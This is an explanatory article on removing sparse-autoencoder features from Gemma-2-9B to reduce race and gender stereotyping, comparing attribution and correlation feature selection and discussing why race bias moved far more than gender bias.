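# Why race and gender bias in language models respond differently when internal features are removed

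## What it means to remove a bias feature from a language model

Language models tend to give stereotyped answers when asked to match jobs with racial groups or genders. Researchers can change those answers by switching off selected parts of a model's internal activity while it runs. Shan and Mueller (2025) tried this on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. They found that one way of choosing the parts cut race bias by about a third, while another nearly doubled it. The same methods applied to gender changed gender bias by at most 7%.

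A feature is a direction in a language model's internal activity that tends to respond to one recognisable kind of content, such as dates or computer code. Removing a feature means subtracting it from that activity, but the effect depends on how the model carries information from its input to its answer.

### From tokens to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table and retrieves a vector, a long list of numbers that stands for that token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and altering model internals, describe each layer as a pair of blocks. The attention block consists of several "heads", which bring in information from other tokens in the text. The feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each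 position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector they received and leave the rest of it in place:

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the vector that enters layer $l$. Each block only adds to this vector, called the residual stream, so at any depth it is the sum of contributions from the original token and all the blocks so far. If a researcher subtracts something at one layer, the later layers receive a vector without it, although they may add something similar back. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. When the text so far ends in "janitor -" and the instructions call for a racial label, those probabilities determine which label the model outputs.

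Early attempts to locate bias looked at individual model components. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) traced gender bias in GPT-2 to small groups of neurons and attention heads. In the small version of the model, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

### Why researchers moved from neurons to features

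A neuron in a language model is one of the intermediate numbers that a feed-forward block computes. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) described the neurons in the first feed-forward layer of language models as often extremely polysemantic. If one neuron responds to both women's names and French cookery, switching it off to reduce gender bias will also disrupt how the model handles French cookery.

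The usual explanation for mixed neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, is superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, states this hypothesis as a model having many more features than dimensions. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to each other, and a model seems to need far more features than that. Some feature directions must then overlap, so a reading along one picks up a little of the others it overlaps with. The model can tolerate this because most features are absent from any given piece of text, so few of them interfere at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that mixed neurons can also arise when a model has enough dimensions for all its features, if the feature directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up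 with the neurons. Under both accounts, finding a feature means finding a direction, which may run across many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that searches for such directions. It takes in the model's activity at one place, for instance the residual stream after a given layer, and works out how strongly each entry in a large dictionary of features is present. On any one token nearly all of these strengths are zero. It then rebuilds the original activity by adding up the few active features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

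$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its strength on this token (zero or more), $b$ is a constant vector, and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Training rewards the SAE for a small error and penalises it for using many features at once, while the language model itself stays frozen. The dictionary is much larger than the vector it describes, typically 16 to 128 times as large according to Zhang and colleagues, though Marks and colleagues used SAEs for the smaller Gemma-2-2B with a factor of eight. Training a full set is expensive. Most outside researchers therefore rely on published ones, and Shan and Mueller took theirs from Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, who released SAEs for every layer of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2.

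An SAE is trained without labels showing which texts concern race or gender. Researchers work out what a feature responds to afterwards by reading the passages where it is most active. The descriptions are often good. Marks and colleagues recruited crowdworkers, who rated features from a small model, Pythia-70M, as significantly more interpretable than neurons. On a grammar task in the same model, about 100 units from the SAE decomposition accounted for most of the performance, whereas around 1,500 neurons accounted for half of it. This comparison somewhat overstates the SAEs' advantage, because the 100 units could include error terms, each of which holds an entire vector of activity that the SAE's features don't capture.

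A readable description of a feature is weak evidence about what the model does. Shi and colleagues warn that a network may not use a feature even when people can describe it well. They also cite work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which sparse autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A feature that activates on female names might therefore play no role in the model's choice of "Female" for a nurse. To test whether it does, a researcher has to change the feature and see whether the model's answer changes.

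### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation sets a feature's strength to zero while the model runs. In the notation above, removing feature $i$ means replacing the activity $x$ with

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,v_i$$

and letting the remaining layers continue from there. Where the feature was inactive, nothing changes. Where it was strongly active, the subtraction is large. Shan and Mueller ablated many features together, at the last token before the dash in each line of the model's answer, so that in "janitor - Hispanic" the change falls on "janitor" and can affect the label that follows.

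Setting a feature to zero is more natural than setting a neuron to zero, because a sparse feature is off most of the time. A neuron may never be near zero in normal operation, so zeroing it can put the model into a state it does not otherwise enter. Researchers often set neurons to their average value instead. Shan and Mueller argue that with a well-trained SAE, zeroing features has the same effect as setting ordinary activity to its average, so their argument depends on the quality of the SAE.

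Marks and colleagues had already used ablation to remove a gender signal from a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies. They deliberately made the problem difficult by using training data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so the data alone gave no way to tell the two apart. A person reviewed the features that influenced the classifier and marked those irrelevant to the task. After the researchers ablated the marked features, the classifier generalised better.

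Activation patching replaces a component's activity instead of deleting it. Marks and colleagues use the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers" as an example. A researcher runs the model on the plural prompt, stores one component's activity, then pastes it in while running the model on the singular prompt. If the model now favours "are" over "is", that component carries information about grammatical number and the output depends on it. Patching is mainly a diagnostic tool, since it needs a second prompt to copy from, but researchers sometimes use it to change behaviour too.

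Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's activity, $x' = x + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. One common way to compute $v$, which Zhang and colleagues describe, is to run the model on prompts that show a trait and prompts that show its opposite, average the activity over each set, and take the difference of the averages. With a fixed $\alpha$, steering shifts the activity by the same amount on every token, so it can overshoot into the opposite bias. Ablation cannot push a feature below zero, because it removes only as much of the feature as each token had.

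None of these operations change the model's weights, so a researcher can undo them by running the model again without them. Their weak point is the choice of which features to remove. Zhang and colleagues note that ablating a feature that serves several purposes can damage all of them, and a feature involved in race bias may well serve another purpose.

### Recognition and stereotyping

Removing a bias feature may also affect the model's ability to recognise which group a name usually belongs to. Shan and Mueller gave the model lists of eight words and told it to write a demographic label beside each one. For a name such as Ming, the answer "Asian" reflects a real pattern in who has that name. This is recognition, and the researchers could check it against a dataset of 400 labelled names. For a profession such as janitor, no racial label is correct, so a model that keeps answering "Hispanic"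 is stereotyping. The prompts are almost identical, which makes it plausible that the model uses some of the same features to produce both answers.

The aim is to reduce stereotyping while keeping the model's ability to recognize race and gender. For Shan and Mueller, a removed feature should have affected the model's answers on tasks where the group is irrelevant, and removing it should not hurt performance on tasks where the group is relevant. They therefore judged most ablations by the bias in the model's profession answers and its accuracy on names. Removing everything the model represents about race or gender would be a cruder way to reduce this bias, and they reject it partly because some legitimate uses, such as identifying minority names in translation or search, depend on that information.

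Some legal and factual questions also require a model to tell groups apart. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduced 16,000 questions to test this. One is about a clothing shop that bans headwear for its staff. Under US law, the shop may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Gemma-2-9B scored between 0.95 and 1.0 on popular fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores a third. Adding instructions to be unbiased to the prompts of three larger models made them worse at recognising real differences in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in some occupation would now answer that neither sex was.

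A model that represents race less can show more racial bias. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3 70B with the aligned version, which was trained further to be helpful and safe. When asked directly whether they agreed with racist associations, the base model agreed 49.6% of the time and the aligned model 8.1%. But when asked to pair "black" and "white" with words like "wallet" and "revolver", the aligned model gave the negative word to "black" in 91.4% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the base model and an expected 50% for an unbiased one. In the smaller 8B models, Sun and colleagues found that the aligned version represented "black" and "white" in these prompts mainly as colours. They suspect that this is why its safety training had no effect there. When they copied in internal activity from a prompt where the words clearly meant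 race, the aligned 8B model's bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, which supports their explanation.

Neither study ablated SAE features, and the Llama result depends on two words with a double meaning, so we can't use these studies to predict what any particular ablation will do. They still give good reason to count a model's reduced ability to recognize groups as a drawback of debiasing, and to be wary of a method that lowers a bias score by removing that ability altogether.

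### Measuring bias in bits

Accuracy works for names, but the profession answers have no right label to score against. Shan and Mueller instead compared the spread of the model's answers with a reference spread, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$KL(P\|R) = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\log_2 \frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

The sum runs over the possible labels $c$. $P(c)$ is the share of the model's answers that went to label $c$, and $R(c)$ is that label's share in the reference. For race and gender, the reference is an even split. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits, and the researchers treat a higher number as more bias.

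Gender has two labels, so $R$ is one half for each. If the model labels "nurse" male half the time and female half the time, every ratio in the formula is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the divergence is 0 bits. If the model always answers "Female", the divergence is $1 \times \log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit. Seven "Female" answers out of eight give about 0.46 bits, less than half the score for eight out of eight, because the divergence is not linear in the share of "Female" answers.

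The researchers asked the model about each of 41 professions eight times, computed a divergence for each profession and averaged the results. The averaging has to come last because Gemma-2-9B answered "Male" 57% of the time overall, so a single divergence computed from all the answers would be close to zero even if the model labelled every engineer male and every nurse female. The average over professions was 0.686 bits, which means that for many jobs the model gave the same answer nearly every time.

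When the reference is an even split, the highest possible score for $n$ labels is $\log_2 n$ bits, which a model reaches by always giving the same answer. The maximum is therefore 1 bit for two genders and 2 bits for the four racial groups in the study (Black, White, Asian and Hispanic). Before any ablation, the race score was 0.910 bits, or 46% of its maximum. The gender score was lower in bits but was 69% of its maximum. An even split is a poor reference for education because jobs differ in the schooling they require, so the researchers compared the model's answers for each profession with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A high education score therefore means that the model's answers differ from the actual workforce, not from an even split.

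## How attribution and correlation choose different features

An SAE gives each layer of Gemma-2-9B thousands of features, so removing a bias requires choosing which ones to set to zero. Shan and Mueller ranked them in two ways. An attribution score estimates how much a feature changes the probability of the model's answer. A correlation score measures how closely a feature's activity tracks a demographic label, whether or not the feature affects the answer. For each score, they selected the 100 features per layer with the largest absolute values, so a score of −0.8 counted as much as one of +0.8.

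### Attribution: estimating a feature's effect

Suppose the model has just written "nurse -" and is about to add "Female". The effect of a feature on that answer, known as its indirect effect, is

$$IE = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{feature}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{feature} = 0)$$

The value is positive if the feature made "Female" more likely and negative if it made "Female" less likely. Researchers could measure this effect exactly by running the model once normally and once with the feature set to zero. But they would need a separate run for every active feature in every layer, repeated for every name and profession.

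Using gradients takes much less computation. A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when a feature's strength changes by a tiny amount, and one backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every feature. Multiplying a feature's gradient by its strength gives a first-order estimate of its effect. This estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the feature's strength, which it usually doesn't. For example, a hypothetical feature might add 4 to the log-odds of "Female", which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Female" to that of "Male". If everything else is balanced, the probability of "Female" is 98% with the feature and 50% without it, so the indirect effect is 0.68. But at 98% the probability has almost stopped rising, so the gradient is tiny and the estimate is only 0.07.

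Integrated gradients, the method Shan and Mueller used, reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between zero and the actual activity:

$$\text{score}_i = f_i \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\right|_{\frac{k}{N}f}$$

Here $f$ is the list of feature strengths, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $m$ is the output of interest and $N$ is the number of steps. Marks and colleagues used ten steps, which gives an estimate of 0.77 for the invented feature, much closer to 0.68. In their tests on Pythia-70M, the simple gradient estimate was accurate for most SAE features but too low in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients did significantly better.

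Shan and Mueller defined the indirect effect in terms of probability, but they took the gradient of the answer's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. A feature that raises the logits of all four racial labels equally doesn't change their relative probabilities, but it still gets a high attribution score. The attribution set can therefore include features that help the model write any racial label, as well as features that favour one race over another.

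In most layers, the top 100 features by attribution held 75–85% of the total, and raising the cutoff to 200 typically added only another 5–10%. In the first layer, the top 100 held only about 30%, so most of the effect there comes from features that the researchers left in place.

### Correlation: tracking a label

For the correlation score, each name or profession gets a yes or a no for a demographic category such as "Female". The Pearson correlation between a feature's activity and a yes/no label is

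$$r_i = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{yes}} - \bar{a}_{\text{no}}}{s_i}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $\bar{a}_{\text{yes}}$ and $\bar{a}_{\text{no}}$ are the feature's average activity on the yes items and the no items, $s_i$ is the standard deviation of its activity, and $q$ is the share of items with a yes. The result lies between −1 and 1. A feature that is equally active on every "Female" item and silent on all the others scores 1, and would still score 1 if no later layer made any use of it.

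The features that correlation finds depend on where the yes/no labels come from. In the label-first format ("White - Jack"), the researchers recorded activity at the demographic label, so correlation finds features that respond to that label. In the label-last format ("Jack - White"), which produced their main results, they recorded activity at the name, before any answer existed, so they used the model's own prediction as the label. For names, this is close to the truth, since the model predicted race correctly 94.9% of the time. For professions, the prediction is the stereotype itself. A feature that responds to medical words but has nothing to do with gender could correlate with "Female" because the model labels nurses female.

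The profession task is also prone to chance correlations. Its 328 answers come from only 41 professions, each repeated eight times. As a rough guide, if each profession counts as one observation, the 100 most correlated of 16,000 unrelated features would reach correlations of about 0.4 by chance. The name task is less prone to this because it has 400 different names.

Correlation also works slightly differently for race and gender, regardless of what the model does internally. With two gender labels, a feature that correlates at +0.6 with "Female" correlates at −0.6 with "Male", so ranking by absolute value gives the same list for both. Race has four labels, so the ranking gives four different lists. A negative correlation is also harder to interpret for race, because a feature that is less active on "Hispanic" items could be responding to any of the other three groups.

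### Responding to input and driving output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) divides features into input features, which capture patterns in the text the model reads, and output features, which change what it writes. Based on this distinction, Shan and Mueller expected the top correlation features to be sensitive to a demographic group in the input, and the top attribution features to be sensitive to the probability of the answer.

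To tell input features from output features, Arad and colleagues multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to produce its output. This gives a ranked list of the tokens the feature would favour if it acted on the output directly. For the input score, they took the tokens that activate the feature most strongly and calculated what share of them appear in the top 20 of this list. For the output score, they turned the feature up sharply while the model read the neutral words "In my experience," and measured how far the listed tokens rose in rank and probability.

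One feature that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Turning it up moderately had no useful effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat the word "school". Another feature, associated with "hair", had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

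In a sample of 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-9B, features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. This pattern was reversed in the last third. Few features had high scores on both measures.

Arad and colleagues report that dropping features with low output scores made SAE steering two to three times as effective, but filtering explains only part of that gain. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, their best score was 0.546, compared with 0.191 in the earlier benchmark. When they reran the benchmark without dropping any features, they got 0.293. Filtering therefore improved the score about 1.9 times at that layer, and only about 1.2 times at layer 31. They also steered with one feature at a time, whereas Shan and Mueller ablated up to 100 per layer.

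An attribution score measures a feature's effect on one particular answer, including any effect that passes through later layers, so it also differs from an output score. An early feature that detects women's names could have no direct influence on the output and still get a high attribution score, because later layers use it to choose "Female". Attribution can therefore include input features if the model relies on them.

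Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give stronger evidence against choosing features by correlation in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* When they gave Gemma-2-9B the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", it predicted "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a statistical method had ranked as most important for the task barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the model's activity much less. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, but the pattern held more widely. Across four combinations of model and SAE, gradient estimates correctly predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91–97% of cases where there was any effect. Predictions from a linear fit between a feature's activity and the output were correct in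 17–35%.

They also proved that more data of the same kind wouldn't generally solve the problem. Ordinary prompts only show how a model responds to the activity they produce, and an ablation can push activity outside that range. Two models could therefore behave identically on every observed prompt but react in opposite ways to the same ablation. Their numbers may overstate the gap in Shan and Mueller's case, though. The linear fit used a feature's activity only at the final token, so it predicted no change for features active only at other tokens. Shan and Mueller, by contrast, recorded and ablated features at the same token.

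The weakness of attribution is that its top features are hard to interpret. Shan and Mueller describe five of the features with the highest attribution scores for race and gender, all from layers 29 to 39 of the 42-layer model. These features respond to dates and numbers, programming syntax and technical language, not to race or gender. The researchers' explanation is that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and associates competence with some groups more than others. But the prompts ask for a strictly formatted list with a dash in every line, so features for code and numbers might only help the model keep to that format. The descriptions fit both explanations. They are also based on the texts that activate each feature, and Arad and colleagues found that such texts are a poor guide to how a feature affects the output.

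### The four sets

Shan and Mueller combined the two rankings into four sets of features and ablated each in turn.

| Set | Features it contains | Expected result of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Top 100 per layer by attribution | The model's original answer becomes less likely |
| Correlation | Top 100 per layer by correlation | Diffuse effects on both bias and recognition |
| Intersection | Features in both lists | The most precise removal of bias, though it may miss some bias features |
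| Non-overlapping | Attribution features that are not in the correlation list | Similar to the attribution set, but weaker |

Removing the intersection nearly doubled race bias when the researchers took the features from the name task. This is surprising because the intersection looks like the safest choice, with only features that both track the group and affect the answer. Removing the whole attribution set, which includes every feature in the intersection, cut race bias by about a third.

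### Why the sign of a score matters

Removing only part of the attribution set can increase bias even when removing the whole set reduces it. This can happen because ranking features by absolute value mixes those that push towards the stereotype with those that push against it. An invented example with two labels shows how.

Suppose a model has to label a profession "Female" or "Male". It starts with log-odds of +0.5 for "Female". Feature A adds 1.5, and feature B subtracts 1.0. The total is 1.0, or a 73% probability of "Female".

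| Features removed | Log-odds of "Female" | Probability of "Female" | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 73% | 0.160 |
| A | −0.5 | 38% | 0.044 |
| B | 2.0 | 88% | 0.473 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 62% | 0.044 |

Removing A cuts the bias by almost three quarters. Removing B nearly triples it, because B was suppressing the stereotype. Both features have large effects, so a ranking by absolute value would select both. If B also correlated with gender and A did not, the intersection would contain only B. Removing the intersection would then make the model much more biased, while removing the full attribution set would make it less biased. Something like this could explain the race result, but Shan and Mueller don't report how many features in each set had negative scores.

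Marks and colleagues ranked features by absolute value to find every part of a model that contributes to a behaviour. This ranking suits that purpose because a feature that suppresses an answer is as much a part of the explanation as one that promotes it. For debiasing, an obvious alternative is to ablate only the features with positive scores for the stereotyped answer, which would leave B in place in the example.

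Even this could overshoot. Suppose the model had started at −0.5 and feature A had added 2.5, with B unchanged. The total would still be 1.0 and the bias still 0.160 bits. But removing A would take the log-odds to −1.5, a strong preference for "Male", and raise the bias to 0.315 bits. Whether an ablation helps depends on both the size and the direction of the change it makes.

### Interactions and split features

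Each attribution score applies to one feature, but an ablation removes many together. Shan and Mueller ablated features in every other layer, about 2,100 features for a full set. The combined effect equals the sum of the individual effects only if no feature's effect depends on the others.

This rule fails in the two-feature example. Removing A lowers the divergence by 0.116 bits and removing B raises it by 0.313, so the sum of the two effects is an increase of 0.197, but removing both lowers it by 0.116. The features don't influence each other here, and their contributions to the log-odds add up. The mismatch arises because the divergence isn't a linear function of the log-odds.

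Inside a real model, components do influence each other. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studied a well-known task in which GPT-2 has to work out who receives something in a sentence. Some attention heads are backups that look unimportant when a researcher tests them one at a time but take over when the main heads are gone. In GPT-2 small, ablating the 26 heads known to handle the task did more damage than ablating all 144 heads in the model. So ablating a set of components can have a smaller effect than ablating only some of them, as happened with race bias.

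Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved that the effect of changing several components together is the sum of their individual effects plus an interaction term for every pair and every larger group. For a single component, they showed that the interaction with the rest of the model tends to grow with the size of the change and disappears where the model's response is linear. This suggests that individual scores are least reliable for the large ablations used to remove bias. However, they worked with attention heads and patching, and nobody has measured the size of the interactions among Shan and Mueller's features.

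*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes measuring interactions between features by keeping random subsets of them, recording how the model's behaviour changes, and calculating how much of that variation the individual effects leave unexplained. A value of 0.05 would mean that the sum of the individual effects explains 95% of the variation. A low value for the race features would make interactions an unlikely explanation for the intersection result and the mixture of positive and negative scores a stronger candidate.

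Another problem is feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several features. It might have separate features for women's first names, feminine job titles and the word "she", but no general feature for "female". If a concept's effect is spread over many features, each one gets a modest score and some may fall outside the top 100. The ablation then removes only part of the concept, and later layers can use the rest. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the features with the highest statistical scores was consistently a suboptimal way to steer a model. Features whose directions were close to the target concept's tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that a good selection should include a feature's near neighbours too.

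### A human check, and what it proved

A person can also review the features before removing them, as in the profession experiment from the previous section. Marks and colleagues call this method SHIFT. They trained the classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses from the Bias in Bios dataset, then tested it on equal numbers of men and women in both jobs. It identified the profession correctly 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned to detect gender. Attribution found 67 features relevant to the classifier's answers, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Ablating those 55 raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54.0%, where 50% would mean no relationship. Automatically selecting the 55 features with the largest effect on gender predictions did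 no better, even though this method used gender labels and the human reviewers did not.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated the procedure by replacing the human reviewer with a language model, and added a test on Amazon product reviews. *SAEBench* (2025) turned the procedure into a standard score for comparing SAEs. The score is the share of the accuracy gap that the ablation closes between the biased classifier and one trained directly on the right concept. By that measure, the ablation in the original Bias in Bios experiment closed about 86% of the gap.

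But the biographies turned out to be an easy test. Ten of the 55 features come directly after the table that converts tokens into vectors, where the model has information about the current word but not the words around it. Ablating only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy, almost as good as the full set. Critics of the test then tried a method without SAE features. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the training biographies, trained a new classifier on the remaining text, and got 93.7%. They objected to the test more than to SHIFT, because if deleting a few words works this well, success on Bias in Bios can't show that SAE features are useful for removing bias.

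One of SHIFT's developers agreed. He thought the experiment still showed that the ablations worked as intended, since the classifier could not recover the gender information another way, but not that SHIFT was better than simpler methods. He acknowledged that SHIFT might have succeeded only because it effectively deleted gendered words. He saw very weak evidence against this in the results for features beyond the first layer. Ablating only those 45 features still raised accuracy to 84%, although accuracy for the worst-served combination of gender and profession reached just 58.5%, compared with 76% for the full set. He also pointed out that SHIFT can reveal a bias nobody had noticed, whereas deleting words requires knowing what to delete.

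This evidence is even weaker for race. English marks gender with a short list of pronouns and titles but has no comparable list for race. A method that removes gender from a biography mainly by finding those words may find little to remove when the only clue to race is a surname or a place of birth. Shan and Mueller's prompts, which contain names or job titles but no pronouns, are a harder test for both kinds of bias.

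## What happened to race and gender bias when features were removed

Shan and Mueller ran their main experiment on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, which Google had trained further to follow requests. They also tried the 2B version, but it matched names to the right race only 61.8% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the larger model. This low accuracy made the 2B model poorly suited to testing whether debiasing damages a model's ability to recognise groups.

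### How the experiment worked

The prompts adapt a word-association test from *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024). That test is based on the Implicit Association Test in psychology, in which people sort words and pictures on a screen. Most people respond faster when "black" is paired with unpleasant things than when it is paired with pleasant ones. In the version for language models, the model reads a list of words and writes one of two group labels beside each. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the score as the sum of the shares of stereotypical pairings in two categories of words, minus 1. A completely stereotyped model scores 1, and a model with no tendency either way scores 0.

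Shan and Mueller used the same style of prompt but scored the answers by KL divergence, which ignores the direction of a stereotype. A model that labeled every nurse male and every engineer female would get the same score as a model that did the reverse.

The Black, White and Hispanic names came from the dataset in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024), in which models wrote emails telling named applicants whether they had got a job. In many settings the models were more likely to accept White applicants than Hispanic ones, although the ranking of groups changed with the wording of the prompt. Discrimination by name therefore depends on the same ability that Shan and Mueller wanted to preserve, linking a name to a group. Shan and Mueller added Asian names from public lists, keeping first names with an estimated probability above 0.7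 of belonging to an Asian person. This gave 50 names for each of eight race–gender groups, and each name appeared in four different lists.

The 41 professions came from WinoBias, a set of test sentences that Zhao, Wang and colleagues built around 40 occupations and the share of women in each (*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, 2018). At least one of the 41, "engineer", isn't on the original list. The model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt would always produce the same answer. Its eight answers for "nurse" could differ only because the other words in the list, or their order, had changed.

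Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on all 42 layers of the base version of Gemma-2-9B but on only three layers of the instruction-tuned version. Shan and Mueller ablated features in every other layer of the instruction-tuned model, so most of their SAEs must have come from the base model. When Lieberum and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by replacing the instruction-tuned model's activity with a base SAE's reconstruction, its predictions worsened only slightly more than with an SAE trained on that model. The base SAEs reconstructed the activity itself less accurately. Lieberum and colleagues speculated that instruction tuning mostly re-weights old features and adds some new ones for chat that matter little for predicting the next word. If one of those new features affects how readily the model assigns a race to a job, the base SAEs could lack it, in which case Shan and Mueller could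 not have ablated it.

For each source task, such as labelling names by race, the researchers removed the four sets of features in turn and tested the model on both names and professions. If recognition and stereotyping use the same features, removing features found using names should also change the answers for professions.

### Race bias moved a long way, in both directions

In the table, higher is better for name accuracy and lower is better for profession bias.

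| Features found on | Set removed | Name accuracy | Profession bias (bits) | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | None (baseline) | 0.949 | 0.910 | |
| Names | Attribution | 0.929 | 0.599 | −34.2% |
| Names | Correlation | 0.952 | 1.125 | +23.6% |
| Names | Intersection | 0.951 | 1.784 | +96.0% |
| Names | Non-overlapping | 0.931 | 0.615 | −32.4% |
| Professions | Attribution | 0.943 | 0.700 | −23.1% |
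| Professions | Correlation | 0.811 | 1.011 | +11.1% |
| Professions | Intersection | 0.946 | 0.911 | +0.1% |
| Professions | Non-overlapping | 0.945 | 0.653 | −28.2% |
| **Gender** | None (baseline) | 0.873 | 0.686 | |
| Names | Attribution | 0.880 | 0.644 | −6.1% |
| Names | Correlation | 0.875 | 0.656 | −4.4% |
| Names | Intersection | 0.875 | 0.688 | +0.3% |
| Names | Non-overlapping | 0.881 | 0.638 | −7.0% |
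| Professions | Attribution | 0.873 | 0.662 | −3.5% |
| Professions | Correlation | 0.876 | 0.690 | +0.6% |
| Professions | Intersection | 0.875 | 0.693 | +1.0% |
| Professions | Non-overlapping | 0.873 | 0.663 | −3.4% |

Before any ablation, the model's answers across all professions were split fairly evenly by race: 28.0% White, 26.8% Black, 26.5% Hispanic and 18.6% Asian. The baseline of 0.910 bits therefore comes mostly from the model giving different racial labels to different jobs, not from favouring one race throughout.

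Removing the attribution features found on names cut racial bias by a third and lowered name accuracy by two percentage points. Removing the correlation features found on the same task raised name accuracy slightly but made the bias worse by almost a quarter. Removing the features found by both methods made the bias far worse, at 1.784 bits out of a possible 2, and the model gave most jobs the same racial label nearly every time. It still identified which race a name suggested with an accuracy of 0.951, so it doesn't need those features to recognise names.

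The attribution set consists of the non-overlapping set and the intersection. Removing the non-overlapping features alone lowered the bias by 0.295 bits, while removing the intersection alone raised it by 0.874 bits. If those effects added up, removing both would have raised the bias by 0.579 bits, but it fell by 0.311. Once the non-overlapping features are gone, removing the intersection as well makes almost no difference. This matches the previous section's invented example, in which one feature holds back a stereotype that another creates. Backup components could produce the same pattern, and these results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Some of the increase from removing the intersection may also come from sparse data. Averaged over all tasks, removing the intersection changed the number of usable answers by more than 25% for 21% of professions, compared with 2.0–2.4%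 for the attribution and non-overlapping sets.

Removing the intersection of the features found on professions did not change race bias, so the near-doubling is specific to features found on names. Removing the professions' correlation set, the features that best track the model's racial guesses about jobs, harmed name recognition more than removing any other set in the experiment, lowering accuracy from 0.949 to 0.811. This is odd because removing the features that best track race across names did not harm name recognition. One possible reason is that, with so few professions, some features correlated by chance, so the set may contain general-purpose features that have little to do with race. Shan and Mueller describe the effect of this ablation on bias as a minimal improvement in their main text, but their results table shows bias rising by 11.1%.

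### Gender bias stayed almost where it was

Across all eight gender ablations, profession bias stayed between 0.638 and 0.693 bits, compared with a baseline of 0.686. Name accuracy stayed between its baseline of 0.873 and 0.881. The methods that moved race bias in opposite directions had nearly the same results for gender.

Shan and Mueller say that removing the attribution features found on names gave the best balance for gender, reducing bias by 6.1%. In their table, the non-overlapping set did marginally better on both measures, but a difference of 0.006 bits is too small to recommend one method over another. Their discussion of fluency also gives 6.1% for features found on professions, but the table gives 3.5%. Three of the eight ablations made gender bias slightly worse, so the claim that all the gender methods helped is somewhat overstated.

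Before ablation, the model was about equally accurate on male names (87.6%) and female names (87.0%). Shan and Mueller found that the errors were concentrated in names whose gender is ambiguous or less commonly marked, such as Anindya, Chiharu and Jiao, and that the model often defaulted to "Female" for them. None of the ablations changed this pattern much.

### Which jobs changed

The averages for race don't show how much the results differed between jobs. After the researchers removed the attribution features found on names, the score for "sheriff" fell by 1.45 bits, "engineer" by 1.27, "cashier" by 1.09 and "developer" by 0.99. Those four jobs account for more than a third of the net improvement across all 41. Scores rose for other jobs, by 0.36 for "janitor", 0.31 for "sewer", 0.26 for "carpenter" and 0.16 for "counselor".

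Shan and Mueller read this as a split between technical and professional jobs, where bias fell, and manual and service jobs, where it sometimes rose. But cashiers do service work and counsellors are professionals, and their scores moved in the opposite direction from the one this split implies. "Sewer" is also a doubtful case, because the list means a person who sews but a model given only the word could take it for a drain. The results do support the claim that the same ablation can make the labels for one job more varied and those for another less so. The 34.2% average doesn't show that bias got worse for janitors.

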